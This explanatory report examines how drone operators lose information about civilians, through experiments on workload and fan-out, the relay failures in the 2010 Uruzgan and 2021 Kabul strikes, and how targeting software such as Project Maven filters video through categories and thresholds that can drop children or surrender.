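Marusich and colleagues (2016) varied the amount of relevant information about a single decision, which none of the experiments above did. They ran two simulations of military command. In the first, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory directed four units around a grid to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and for each one the participant received one, five or nine reports of its location. Each report had a 50% chance of being correct and was otherwise off by one square. Participants could therefore work out a target's exact location by combining several reports. For example, if one report placed it at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

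| Reports per target | Average time to capture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 seconds |
| 5 | 21.1 seconds |
| 9 | 21.1 seconds |

The differences between these times are not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the same reports to an algorithm that combined them perfectly. It was much faster with five reports than with one, and only slightly faster still with nine. The extra reports therefore contained useful information that the participants failed to use.

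The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One student in each pair interpreted the reports and the other moved the units. In some pairs each student saw only the information for their own role, and in others both saw everything. Sharing everything had no significant effect on capture times, but it lowered the students' ratings of their own situation awareness, from 3.32 to 3.04 on a four-point scale, and their trust in their partners, from 3.76 to 3.42.

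So performance and situation awareness did not change together. The students rated their own awareness after each round, and Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may reflect confidence more than understanding. Perhaps the students who saw everything understood the game just as well but felt less sure of it. That would have some benefit in a drone crew, since a crew that feels less sure has a reason to check. An experiment could distinguish understanding from confidence by asking factual questions during the task, such as how many people are in the courtyard.

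Mislabeling the sources hurt performance more than adding information did. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. When the display swapped their reliability labels, capture took an average of 17.0 seconds, compared with 13.2 seconds without labels and 11.2 with correct ones. Only the slowdown from the false labels was statistically significant. Operators may therefore do better with no rating of an informant than with a wrong one.

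Marusich and colleagues cite civilian studies in which extra information made decisions worse. In one, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against frost. Those who could request any or all of several extra forecasts made worse decisions than those given a fixed selection, and most requested several. Letting drone operators call up whatever information they want may therefore not solve the problem of having too much.

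### How many drones one person can supervise

The best-known way to estimate an operator's capacity is a formula for "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can effectively run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. In its usual form it is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

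Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore its performance. If a drone can go 120 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, the operator can attend to four others during those 120 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 drones.

Now suppose the operator must also spend 60 seconds per visit checking for civilians. Interaction time rises to 90 seconds and fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 90 + 1 = 2.3, which in practice means two drones. The operator could still handle all five if each drone could run unattended for six minutes at a time, or if the operator skipped the check. A commander who looks only at the number of drones in the air would not notice that the check had been skipped.

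The formula also fits current practice in Ukraine reasonably well. If a heavy bomber flies itself for 25 minutes on the way out and the pilot needs five minutes to line up the strike, fan-out is six, close to the five bombers that Lasar's Group assigns to one pilot. But the 25 minutes measure how long the aircraft can fly unaided, not how long the pilot's knowledge of the target stays accurate.

That second kind of neglect time can be much shorter, because an empty street may fill with people before the operator checks it again. If the operator's knowledge of who is nearby stays accurate for only 30 seconds and each check takes 90 seconds, fan-out is 30 ÷ 90 + 1 = 1.3. The operator can then responsibly supervise only one drone, no matter how well the others fly.

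Waiting is missing from the formula too. Cummings and Mitchell add it to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | 120 s | 30 s | 0 s | 5 |
| The same, with waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 30 s | 3 |
| With a check for civilians | 120 s | 90 s | 0 s | 2 |
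| With the check, and a scene that changes quickly | 30 s | 90 s | 0 s | 1 |

In the experiment, including the waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. The reduction was smallest, at 36%, for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

The original formula assumes that drones need help one at a time. But two may reach their targets together, and the second then either waits 90 seconds or gets a hurried check. The operator's average workload can look low even when this happens, because the operator may have had nothing to do for the previous ten minutes. The formula also assumes that the operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. Under that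 limit, an operator can handle three drones instead of five, or one instead of two when a civilian check is included.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge some of these problems, pointing out that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) identifies another problem, which is that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots the operator can handle. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated this number.

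Counting drones per operator makes less sense with a true swarm, because the operator directs the group and sees a combined picture of what its drones have detected. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review that concentrates on disaster response, stresses that software has already filtered, merged and ranked what such an operator sees. One person can nominally supervise a hundred drones this way. But checking a proposed strike for civilians takes no less time with a larger swarm. An operator who needs 90 seconds per check will fall behind if the swarm proposes strikes more often than that. This is an extrapolation from the arithmetic, since the experiments above used four drones.

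### Is the trouble too much data or too little time?

More data does not always lower performance. A few seconds of video contain far more data than a still, and they made the US Army's costumed actors much easier to tell apart. In the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people did not perform significantly worse with nine reports per target than with one. People who complain of overload may mean only that more data lowers performance when nobody gets more time or staff to deal with it.

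The second claim has better support. Observers with nine displays missed three times the share of events that observers with four did, and participants left their drones unattended for longer when they had 13 changes of plan than when they had seven. But a fixed crew does not always perform worse as data grows. Marusich's participants had the same few seconds per target throughout, and the extra reports did not help them.

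None of the experiments described here increased time or staff along with the data, so they don't show how much of the loss extra people would recover. Marusich and colleagues expect that people with a simple task and no time pressure would keep improving as information increased, but they didn't test this. A study could measure the effect of extra staff by varying the number of video feeds and the number of viewers independently and counting the bystanders each team missed.

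Adding viewers might help less than expected. If two viewers each have a 55% chance of missing the woman with the parcel, both will miss her 30% of the time, provided their lapses are independent. If both are following the same fight, their lapses probably coincide, and the figure stays closer to 55%. Everyone who was told to look for her saw her. They knew exactly what to expect, which a crew usually doesn't, but their result suggests that a second viewer is more useful with a separate job, such as looking only for bystanders, than watching the target too.

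## How human relays lose information: the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes

A second team of viewers helps only if its observations reach the person who decides whether to strike. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, partly because a Predator crew in Nevada had described them as a likely Taliban force. Three hours before the attack, video analysts in Florida watching the same drone feed had reported children beside the vehicles. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* gives the American count as 15 or 16 men killed and 12 people wounded, including a woman and three children. Elders from the passengers' villages counted 23 dead, including boys aged three and four.

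*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) describes the Uruzgan strike as the only armed drone operation with a detailed public record. Major General Timothy McHale investigated it for the US Army, and the American Civil Liberties Union went to court to obtain his file of more than 2,000 pages. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the crew's cockpit conversations and radio messages. The geographer Derek Gregory used the whole file to reconstruct the operation minute by minute, beginning with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* (Geographical Imaginations). The text chat is missing, apart from messages that witnesses read out or recalled in interviews, so the wording of some reports is uncertain.

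At about 3 a.m., 12 American special forces soldiers landed with about 50 Afghan soldiers and police at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. Their captain, the ground commander, had authority to order a strike. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), he could see neither the drone's video nor the text chat. He had left the portable video receiver behind as impractical for the mission, and the Predator crew did not know this.

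A report from the analysts had to go through four hand-offs to reach the ground commander. The analysts typed it into a chat window, an intelligence coordinator in Nevada read it aloud, the pilot radioed it to an air controller at Khod, and the controller told the commander. The analysts had no direct line to the controller and could not hear what the pilot told him.

### From "children" to "adolescents"

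At 5:36 a.m. the analysts typed that there was at least one child near one of the vehicles. In Nevada, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the camera operator swore, asked where, and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts should have said "possible child", and that they were quicker to report children than rifles. At 5:38 the analysts typed that there were two children. The pilot then radioed the controller that there were "two possible children".

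The word "possible" probably came from the pilot. An intelligence sergeant read the earlier chat messages into the record at McHale's request, and none of those about children contained the word, although the sergeant later insisted that everything had been "possible" before the attack. The pilot said that he used the word whenever the analysts reported something his crew was not sure of. This habit is defensible, because the crew had not seen a child themselves and had a sharper picture than the analysts, whose video had lost quality as it travelled across the network.

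But "possible" merged two judgements, the analysts' firm one and the crew's doubtful one. If the pilot had said that the analysts saw two children and his crew saw none, the ground commander would have known that they disagreed and could have asked for another look. The analysts' firmness was also informative. The lead analyst, who worked for a contractor, told McHale that she had to be "100 per cent OK" with any assessment she made.

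The second change came two hours later, at 7:38, while the vehicles were stopped for repairs. The pilot radioed that the analysts counted 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12 years old without consulting the analysts, and the pilot passed on "early teens". The analysts then agreed, and soon reduced the count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The vehicles actually carried as many as four children under six.

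Holder points out that the wording changed during those two minutes but the scene on the ground did not. The crew were not solely to blame for the new wording, since the analysts accepted it. Nobody had much basis for estimating age, because a drone camera shows little of a person's height. The camera had also been pointed for most of the night at the leading pickup, which carried only men, while the women and children sat in the other two vehicles, mostly out of frame.

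The change of words mattered because the presence of children is evidence about who the adults are. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ground commander is 80% sure the vehicles carry fighters, and that observers would see young children in 5% of Taliban convoys and 50% of civilian ones. A definite sighting of a child should lower his estimate to 29%. If he takes "possible" to mean an even chance that children are there, his estimate should fall only to 58%. If he hears "adolescents", and adolescents are equally common in both kinds of convoy, his estimate should stay at 80%. Two modest changes of wording can therefore remove all the evidence a report gave about who was in the vehicles.

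Holder finds no point in the transcript where anyone suggested that the passengers might not be Taliban. The crew and the controller treated the children as a possible obstacle to attacking a legitimate target, and they no longer saw that obstacle once the children were described as adolescents who might fight.

### How reports of weapons travelled

Reports of weapons went through the same people and came out stronger.

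| Stage | Children | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' chat messages, 5:34 to 5:38 | One child, then two | A "possible weapon" |
| Pilot's radio message, 5:38 | Two "possible children" | A "possible rifle" |
| Pilot and controller, 7:38 to 7:40 | Early teens, then one adolescent | "the weapons we've identified" |

The pilot passed on the possible weapon immediately and without complaint. By 5:38 the ground commander had been told in one message of a possible rifle and two possible children, although the analysts had expressed doubt only about the weapon. At 7:40 the controller announced that the commander had positive identification, based on the weapons, the passengers' apparent age and sex, and intercepted Taliban radio messages.

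Reports elsewhere overstated the number and type of weapons. At 5:36 an officer at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar logged 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". About an hour later, the lieutenant leading the helicopters radioed that he was responding to trucks with heavy weapons. The Predator crew never identified a heavy weapon. The only earlier mention of one that Gregory could find was in a 3:30 report about other fighters south of the village, made before the vehicles were first sighted. McHale concluded that observers had positively identified just three weapons in three and a half hours. Holder writes that even those sightings were wrong, because the passengers had no weapons.

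The request for helicopters also became more alarming as it was relayed. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, in case of an attack. The helicopter crews heard that troops were in contact with the enemy, meaning already exchanging fire, and took off in a hurry to rescue them.

The clearest omission concerned the vehicles' direction. They first appeared five or six kilometres from the nearest troops, heading towards Khod. Just before 7 a.m. two fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west. At about 7:10 the lead analyst typed that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were "too far away from blue forces [the Americans and their allies] to be flanking". The coordinator replied that the jets had spooked the drivers. The pilot never passed on the analyst's view. He told McHale that assuming a flanking move was the safest choice for the soldiers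 on the ground. An Air Force inquiry later defended him for reporting only positions and leaving the interpretation to the ground commander. But the commander did not know that a trained analyst disagreed with him, which weakens that defence.

### What headquarters knew

Officers in Kandahar could watch the video and read the chat, and some drew the opposite conclusion from the same reports. The headquarters' lawyer, who arrived shortly after 8 a.m., thought the video quality was fairly poor and reasoned that anyone the analysts could still recognise as a child must be quite young. He also saw no sign of hostile intent and advised against a strike. His colleagues agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

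The ground commander did not learn of this plan. Headquarters could reach him only by typing a message to the Predator crew, whose pilot would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. The officers saw no need to hurry, because the vehicles were now nearly 13 kilometres from Khod. The helicopters fired at about 8:45. The commander testified that between 8:20 and 8:30 he had reported his intention to strike, but the surviving record of his pre-strike reports ends at 6:50. The officer on duty in Kandahar said they would have stopped the attack if they had received such a report.

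### The crew, the workload or the expectation of attack

McHale put much of the blame on the Predator crew. In his report, he called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and concluded that they had deprived the ground commander of vital information (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*). He also blamed command posts for failing to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were harmless (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010).

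One of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm the target and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments. The crew's squadron commander replied that the grumbling had stayed inside the cockpit and never affected the radio messages, and that the air controller had wanted a strike before the crew did. The timeline contradicts his claim about the grumbling, since the pilot complained that the word "possible" was missing and then used it on the radio about a minute later. But the commander was right about the controller, who called the vehicles "bad" at 4:54, 15 minutes before the crew first saw them.

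The timeline supports McHale on the flanking report but only partly on the children, because the controller heard about them twice and people at Kandahar also knew. If the crew had passed on every message word for word, the ground commander would have had a better chance of judging the situation correctly, but the controller might still have asked whether the children were old enough to fight.

Air Force and Army officials offered a different explanation in 2011, telling Shanker and Richtel that the underlying cause was information overload. They said the crew had to follow the video along with dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and did not focus enough on the reports of children. One officer thought slowing down and thinking deliberately would have prevented the deaths.

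Overload explains the crew's behavior poorly. They responded to the first report of a child at once, argued about it and passed it on within about two minutes. They also had time to spare. Over the following hours they repeatedly discussed whether one vehicle was a Chevrolet, a Ford or a Jeep, and the convoy did not move for about 45 minutes from 7:25. Overload should also have weakened reports of children and reports of weapons about equally, but the reports of weapons grew stronger while the reports of children grew weaker.

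Overload explains more in the ground commander's case. While he followed the convoy, he was also running a search in which his men detained 70 people. He was listening to translations of Taliban radio traffic, and his outposts were reporting that families were leaving their villages. McHale described him as "overly tasked". Overload may also have done harm indirectly, if busy people rely more on their expectations.

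Gregory argues that the crew joined an interpretation others had already formed and then strengthened it. This best explains the direction of the changes. When the crew could not see weapons, they concluded that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the crew took it as something the Taliban do. The crew may have mistaken a man helping a child into a vehicle for a scuffle, because a minute later the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields". The turn to the west was interpreted as an attempt to flank.

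The expectation had a real basis, since intercepted messages called fighters to gather at Khod and the American team had fought in the area before. But nothing firmly linked those messages to these vehicles.

In hindsight, almost any mistake can look like the result of an expectation, so it helps to compare people who saw the same video. The analysts and the lawyer were not convinced that an attack was coming, but a colonel at Bagram air base was. He had learned on waking that troops were in contact, and he walked into his operations room asking "Have we dropped?" He then pressed Kandahar for a strike because he believed the vehicles were getting closer to Khod, although an icon on the video feed showed them heading south-west. People seem to have been influenced more by what they had heard beforehand than by what was on the screen, though the comparison is rough because they also had different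 jobs.

Holder adds that the crew's job inclined them towards finding grounds to fire. The controller had called them in to find weapons, because without weapons the rules of engagement would not allow the strike he wanted. On this view, they treated each report as a step towards permission to fire or an obstacle to it, which would explain why they welcomed a doubtful report of a rifle but resisted a definite report of a child. Holder doesn't claim that they knew there were young children and lied about it.

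The expectation of attack and the assignment to find weapons probably explain most of what happened to the reports of children. The failure to pass on the analyst's view on flanking was more ordinary, although the expectation of attack made it easier.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. A strike cell in Qatar had followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours, believing it was part of a plot against the city's airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated more attacks were imminent.

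Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a public summary of his classified report, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no violation of law and concluded that those involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat.

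Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports an example from Said's briefing. The strike cell saw Ahmadi stop at a suspected Islamic State location and saw someone hand over a computer bag. Such bags are common, but this one seemed suspicious because the airport attacker had used one. Said thought the intelligence about a plot had probably been sound and the mistake was connecting it to this house and car. The American team at Khod had similarly connected real Taliban messages to the wrong vehicles.

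In Kabul, too, the support teams who operated the aircraft could relay context to the strike cell only through a secure chat. In the Uruzgan case, readers can trace the word "children" from message to message. But the summary of the Kabul investigation contains no messages, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody sent a warning or whether somebody did and others ignored or softened it.

### What a later review can establish

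Said also found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the compound. He told reporters that viewers could easily have missed the child in real time, according to a news report on WebJosh.

Unlike someone watching live, a reviewer can stop the video, enlarge it and replay it, and he has no other car to follow. Most importantly, he knows that children died there, so he knows what to look for. In the alley experiment, everyone given that kind of knowledge saw the woman. Finding a child on the recording therefore shows that the camera captured one, but not how many people watching live would have noticed.

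In Kabul, even a viewer who spotted the child immediately would have had little time to pass on a warning. In Uruzgan, about two minutes passed between the analysts' first message about a child and the pilot's radio call. A warning relayed at that speed in Kabul would have arrived at roughly the moment of launch.

Investigators could measure how noticeable the child was by showing the unedited video once, at normal speed, to analysts who have the same briefing and tasks as the original team but don't know the outcome. They could mix it with similar clips that contain no child. If nine in ten analysts reported the child and few reported children who weren't there, the original team's failure would look like carelessness. If only one in ten reported the child, careful people would usually have missed the child too, and preventing the same mistake would require changes to the equipment, the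 staffing or the time allowed.

The analysts in Uruzgan reported children at the time, so hindsight is less of a problem for that fact. It still affects how we judge the crew for doubting the analysts, who also endorsed sightings of rifles that did not exist. The crew had no way of knowing which of the analysts' reports would turn out to be right.

### How far two strikes can be generalised

Both strikes are public knowledge because they killed civilians, so they can't show how often relays fail. There may be many missions in which an analyst typed "child", the pilot repeated it and the commander held fire, but nobody had reason to publish those transcripts. Holder accepts that a single case can't show how common such failures are, but suspects that the problem is wider, partly because McHale's investigators treated much of what the crew did as normal practice. This is some evidence of a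 wider problem, but estimating the failure rate would require the chat and radio logs of a random sample of missions, including those that ended without a strike.

The two cases also cannot show that removing the relay would have helped. If the ground commander at Khod had been able to watch the video, he would have seen a blurred, intermittent picture while expecting an attack. The officer in charge at Kandahar, who did have the video, told Gregory that his staff tended to rely more on the text chat than on their "scratchy picture".

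The Uruzgan strike shows that a fact can be visible on the video, noticed by an analyst and typed into the chat, and still reach the decision-maker in a form that does not affect the decision. More sensors or analysts would not have fixed that. Someone who approves a target from a software summary depends on a report much as the ground commander at Uruzgan did. But both the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes involved remotely piloted drones and human relays, so neither is direct evidence about the use of software summaries.

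After Uruzgan, the American command reprimanded four officers and ordered training that included standard terminology. McHale recommended abolishing the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and later Army guidance warned that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about intent. These changes are sensible, but a list of banned words would not have included "possible", which the pilot could use honestly even though it weakened the analysts' report.

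## How software chooses what the operator sees

In the Uruzgan strike, analysts in Florida chose what to report from the video, and a pilot in Nevada chose how to word it. Software now makes some of these choices before anyone watches the video. The best-known example began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to analyse drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes an early demonstration that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. All six branches of the American armed forces now use the Maven Smart System, a much larger platform that Palantir built for the project.

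An operator who relies on a system like Maven sees only the information that remains after several rounds of selection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the project's purpose as combining live data from drones, radar, satellites and text. The software uses these data to detect threats, study people's routines and track targets, so that forces can strike faster. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

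### From video to alert

Most video filters work in roughly the same way, and a hypothetical scene shows where they can lose facts. A drone films a house at midday. In the courtyard, six adults are laying out food for a family gathering. One has a toddler on her hip, and a boy of about five sits in the shade of a wall. On the road outside, a man has put down his rifle and raised his hands.

Long before the flight, engineers chose a list of categories, such as "person", "car", "lorry" and "rifle". They trained the software on thousands of images in which people had marked examples of each. The software can only use categories on the list. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson compared the early technology to a commercial program that labels a film scene as it plays: "motorbike, vehicle, basket, marketplace".

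During the flight, the software draws a box around each part of the frame that resembles one of its categories. It often draws several boxes around the same object, so detectors commonly delete a box that largely overlaps another with a higher confidence score. If one adult stands behind another, the software may delete one adult's box as a duplicate. The toddler and his mother form a single shape and may get only one box.

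Each box has a score between 0 and 1 for how well its contents match the category. An adult in full sun might score 0.95 and the boy in the shade 0.35. The score is not necessarily a probability. Software trained on footage from one country can give high scores to wrong labels in another, because the rocks, shadows and clothes look different there.

The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold. If the designer has set the threshold at 0.5, the boy's box is discarded, and all later steps treat his corner of the courtyard as empty ground.

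Next, the software links boxes from successive frames into tracks and merges them with other data, such as phone locations and intelligence files. If a phone associated with a fighter is somewhere within 30 metres of the house, the software may assign it to the nearest man, whose symbol on the map then carries the fighter's name. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates another kind of merging with a fictional character called Christo. Software combines his calls, social-media contacts and movements into a score from 1 to 10. He scores seven, and the software classifies everyone with seven or more as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, which includes posts that the analyst can read only in machine translation.

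When the software has dozens of tracks to show, it puts the most important at the top. If "important" means likely to be a valuable target, the fighter's phone raises the house's rank, but the family meal doesn't lower it. The operator then gets an alert, perhaps a red symbol labeled "possible fighter with five others".

Small losses at each step add up. If detection, the threshold, merging, ranking and the wording of the alert each preserve 95% of the relevant facts they receive, only about 77% reach the operator.

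### Facts that have no category

With a lower threshold, the software would not have filtered out the boy. It still would not have identified the surrender or the family gathering, because it had no category for either. The man on the road might score 0.97 as a "person", but that score doesn't measure whether he is surrendering. If the software also detects his rifle, the alert may label him as armed.

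Surrender is hard to turn into a category because it unfolds over several seconds and depends on what the person intends. Engineers could train software to detect raised hands, but it would miss a man who surrenders by lying face down and might flag somebody hanging up laundry. Even an unreliable category could be useful if it prompted a person to look. A family gathering is even harder to categorize because it differs from a meeting of fighters mostly in how the people are related and why they came, and neither is visible in any one box the software draws around a person or object.

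A badly chosen category can be worse than a missing one. In Airwars' story, software classifies four people loading boxes as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. This is almost the same phrase that Major General McHale wanted to abolish after Uruzgan. Software could automatically apply the label to every man and tall adolescent who walks past the camera.

The choice of categories also depends on what the buyer wants to find. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If he is right, engineers have more reason to add another type of rocket launcher to the list than to add children, wounded people or weddings. This is an inference from the systems' purpose, and outsiders can't easily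 check it for Maven, which has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Maven is advisory, and its users can in principle still look at the video. A drone that selects its own targets would also depend on categories and thresholds, but nobody would be watching to notice a surrender that the software could not label. The evidence from Maven doesn't show how often such a drone would miss a surrender.

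### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a force adds a category for children and runs the filter on 10,000 short clips, 50 of which show a child. The filter flags 90% of the clips with a child and 2% of the clips without one. It therefore finds 45 of the 50 clips with a child and misses five, and it wrongly flags 199 of the other 9,950. Only 45 of the 244 alerts (18%) are correct.

An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alert can check them all in about two hours, while checking every clip at that pace would take 83 hours.

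The designer can lower the threshold to detect more of the children. Suppose the filter now finds 98% of them and gives false alarms on 10% of the other clips. The table compares the two settings with two better detectors.

| Filter | Clips with a child found | Clips with a child missed | False alarms | Total alerts | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold (90% found, 2% false alarms) | 45 | 5 | 199 | 244 | 2.0 hours |
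| Lower threshold (98% found, 10% false alarms) | 49 | 1 | 995 | 1,044 | 8.7 hours |
| Better detector (98% found, 2% false alarms) | 49 | 1 | 199 | 248 | 2.1 hours |
| Better detector (90% found, 0.2% false alarms) | 45 | 5 | 20 | 65 | 0.5 hours |

Lowering the threshold finds four more clips but takes 6.7 more hours, or about 1 hour 40 minutes per clip. Moving a threshold therefore reduces undersupply only by increasing oversupply, or the reverse. Only a better detector can reduce misses without adding false alarms, or the reverse, and someone still has to decide how to divide the gain between the two. No detector will find a child who is indoors or outside the frame.

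The lower threshold finds four more clips with a child but adds 796 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if missing such a clip is more than 199 times as bad as checking a false alarm. Most people would agree that missing one is that much worse when the analyst has a free day. During an operation, though, the analyst may have to take the 30 seconds for each check from watching the target or checking another alert.

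Lowering the threshold can reduce the number of children found if analysts get no more time. An analyst can check 240 alerts in two hours. At the original threshold, those 240 include about 44 of the clips with a child, but at the lower threshold, with the alerts in random order, they include only about 11. Ranking the alerts by score solves this problem because the first 240 are then nearly the same as before, but ranking them by the military value of the place would not.

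Time was short in Iran. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people shared the work, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but it suggests why commanders would resist a setting that quadruples the number of warnings.

The proportion of correct alerts also depends on how common children are in the area. If only five of the 10,000 clips show a child, the original filter still produces about 200 false alarms, and only 2% of its alerts are correct. An operator who learns to ignore alerts there may keep ignoring them in a village full of children.

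Which kind of error endangers civilians also depends on whether the filter is looking for civilians or fighters. If a child detector misses a child, the child may be killed, whereas a false alarm wastes time. A false alarm from a fighter detector can put a farmer on a target list, while a miss may let a fighter escape. A cautious force would therefore need separate thresholds, a low one for signs of civilians and a high one for signs of fighters.

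### When there is no alert

The absence of an alert is informative only to someone who knows what the filter can detect. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 30% chance that a child is visible in a courtyard, and the filter gives no alert. If the filter detects 90% of children and gives false alarms on 2% of clips without a visible child, the operator should lower the estimate to 4%. If it detects only 30% of children in this terrain, the estimate should fall only to 23%. If it has no category for children, the estimate should stay at 30%. The screen looks the same in all three cases, so an operator who wrongly assumes the first will greatly underestimate the chance that a child is there.

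An empty patch on the map may mean that the software searched and found nothing, that no camera covered the area, that a detection fell just below the threshold, or that the object had no category. Unless the designer marks these cases differently, they all look like empty ground. Tracking software can also fill gaps. If it loses a man behind a building and picks up somebody similar on the other side, it may draw one unbroken line, which hides the gap and the possibility that they are different people. After the system discards weaker detections, the remaining symbols look neat and consistent, and nothing on the map suggests that anything is missing. One possible remedy is to give operators access to the discarded data.

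A similar misunderstanding may have contributed to an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Tomahawks are cruise missiles, so the case concerns the data behind a target, not what a drone crew could see.

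*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) appeared in July, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November. The available account comes from officials who spoke to journalists. The officials blamed overreliance on AI, but also flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline overstates what they said.

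凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American press coverage, adds that American intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

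A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Both accounts could be true, because the staff may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the data were current, when the software did not check whether they were. It is unclear from Palantir's reply whether the interface showed planners how old the data were. A better image detector would not have helped if nobody ran it on a recent picture of the school. Analysts had already recognized the place as a school, but that information was lost when their notes did not reach the database that planners used.

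### What filters find that people miss

These weaknesses have to be weighed against how much people miss without help. In an experiment by Sulman and colleagues, observers watching nine displays missed 60% of events. Unlike software, people can also get bored after 12 hours or become absorbed in one part of the screen.

People have also missed civilians in actual strikes. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter Mariam, who were 22 and four according to Pulitzer Center (2023). They had caught a ride in a pickup truck. Truthout reports that members of the strike cell argued about how many people were in the truck, mistook Luul for a man and never saw Mariam. Maven had already arrived in Somalia, but no public evidence links the software to the strike.

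Kraus recounts that American special operators in Somalia at first found the Maven software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

The software could still have been useful despite that error rate. In the example with 10,000 clips, the original filter found 45 of the 50 clips with a child and saved 81 hours, even though 82% of its alerts were wrong. To judge Maven the same way, we would need to know how many people and vehicles it missed, which means somebody has to watch the footage that produced no alerts.

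Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays another of Manson's figures, that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These models missed most of what was there if "accuracy" means the share of real objects found, but they could still have been useful if it means the share of detections that were right. In either case, the drop in new terrain is a reason not to rely on test results from familiar places.

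The software has since improved and spread, but the public evidence consists mostly of successes. Kraus reports that in 2022 an American army corps used Maven to pass as many as 267 potential targets to Ukraine in one day. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, Maven has also detected Iranian missiles on their way to Israel, rocket launchers in Yemen and drug boats in the Caribbean. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems largely worked as programmed in the 2026 Iran war, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. These reports are good evidence that modern filters can find many military objects in the field, but much weaker evidence that they can identify children or surrendering soldiers, who are smaller or need more interpretation than a rocket launcher.

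A viewer and a software filter might miss fewer events together than either would alone. If the viewer misses 60% of events and the filter misses 10%, together they miss only 6%, provided that their failures are independent. Often they won't be, because shade and trees hide people from both. The benefit also depends on the viewer continuing to look at places without alerts.

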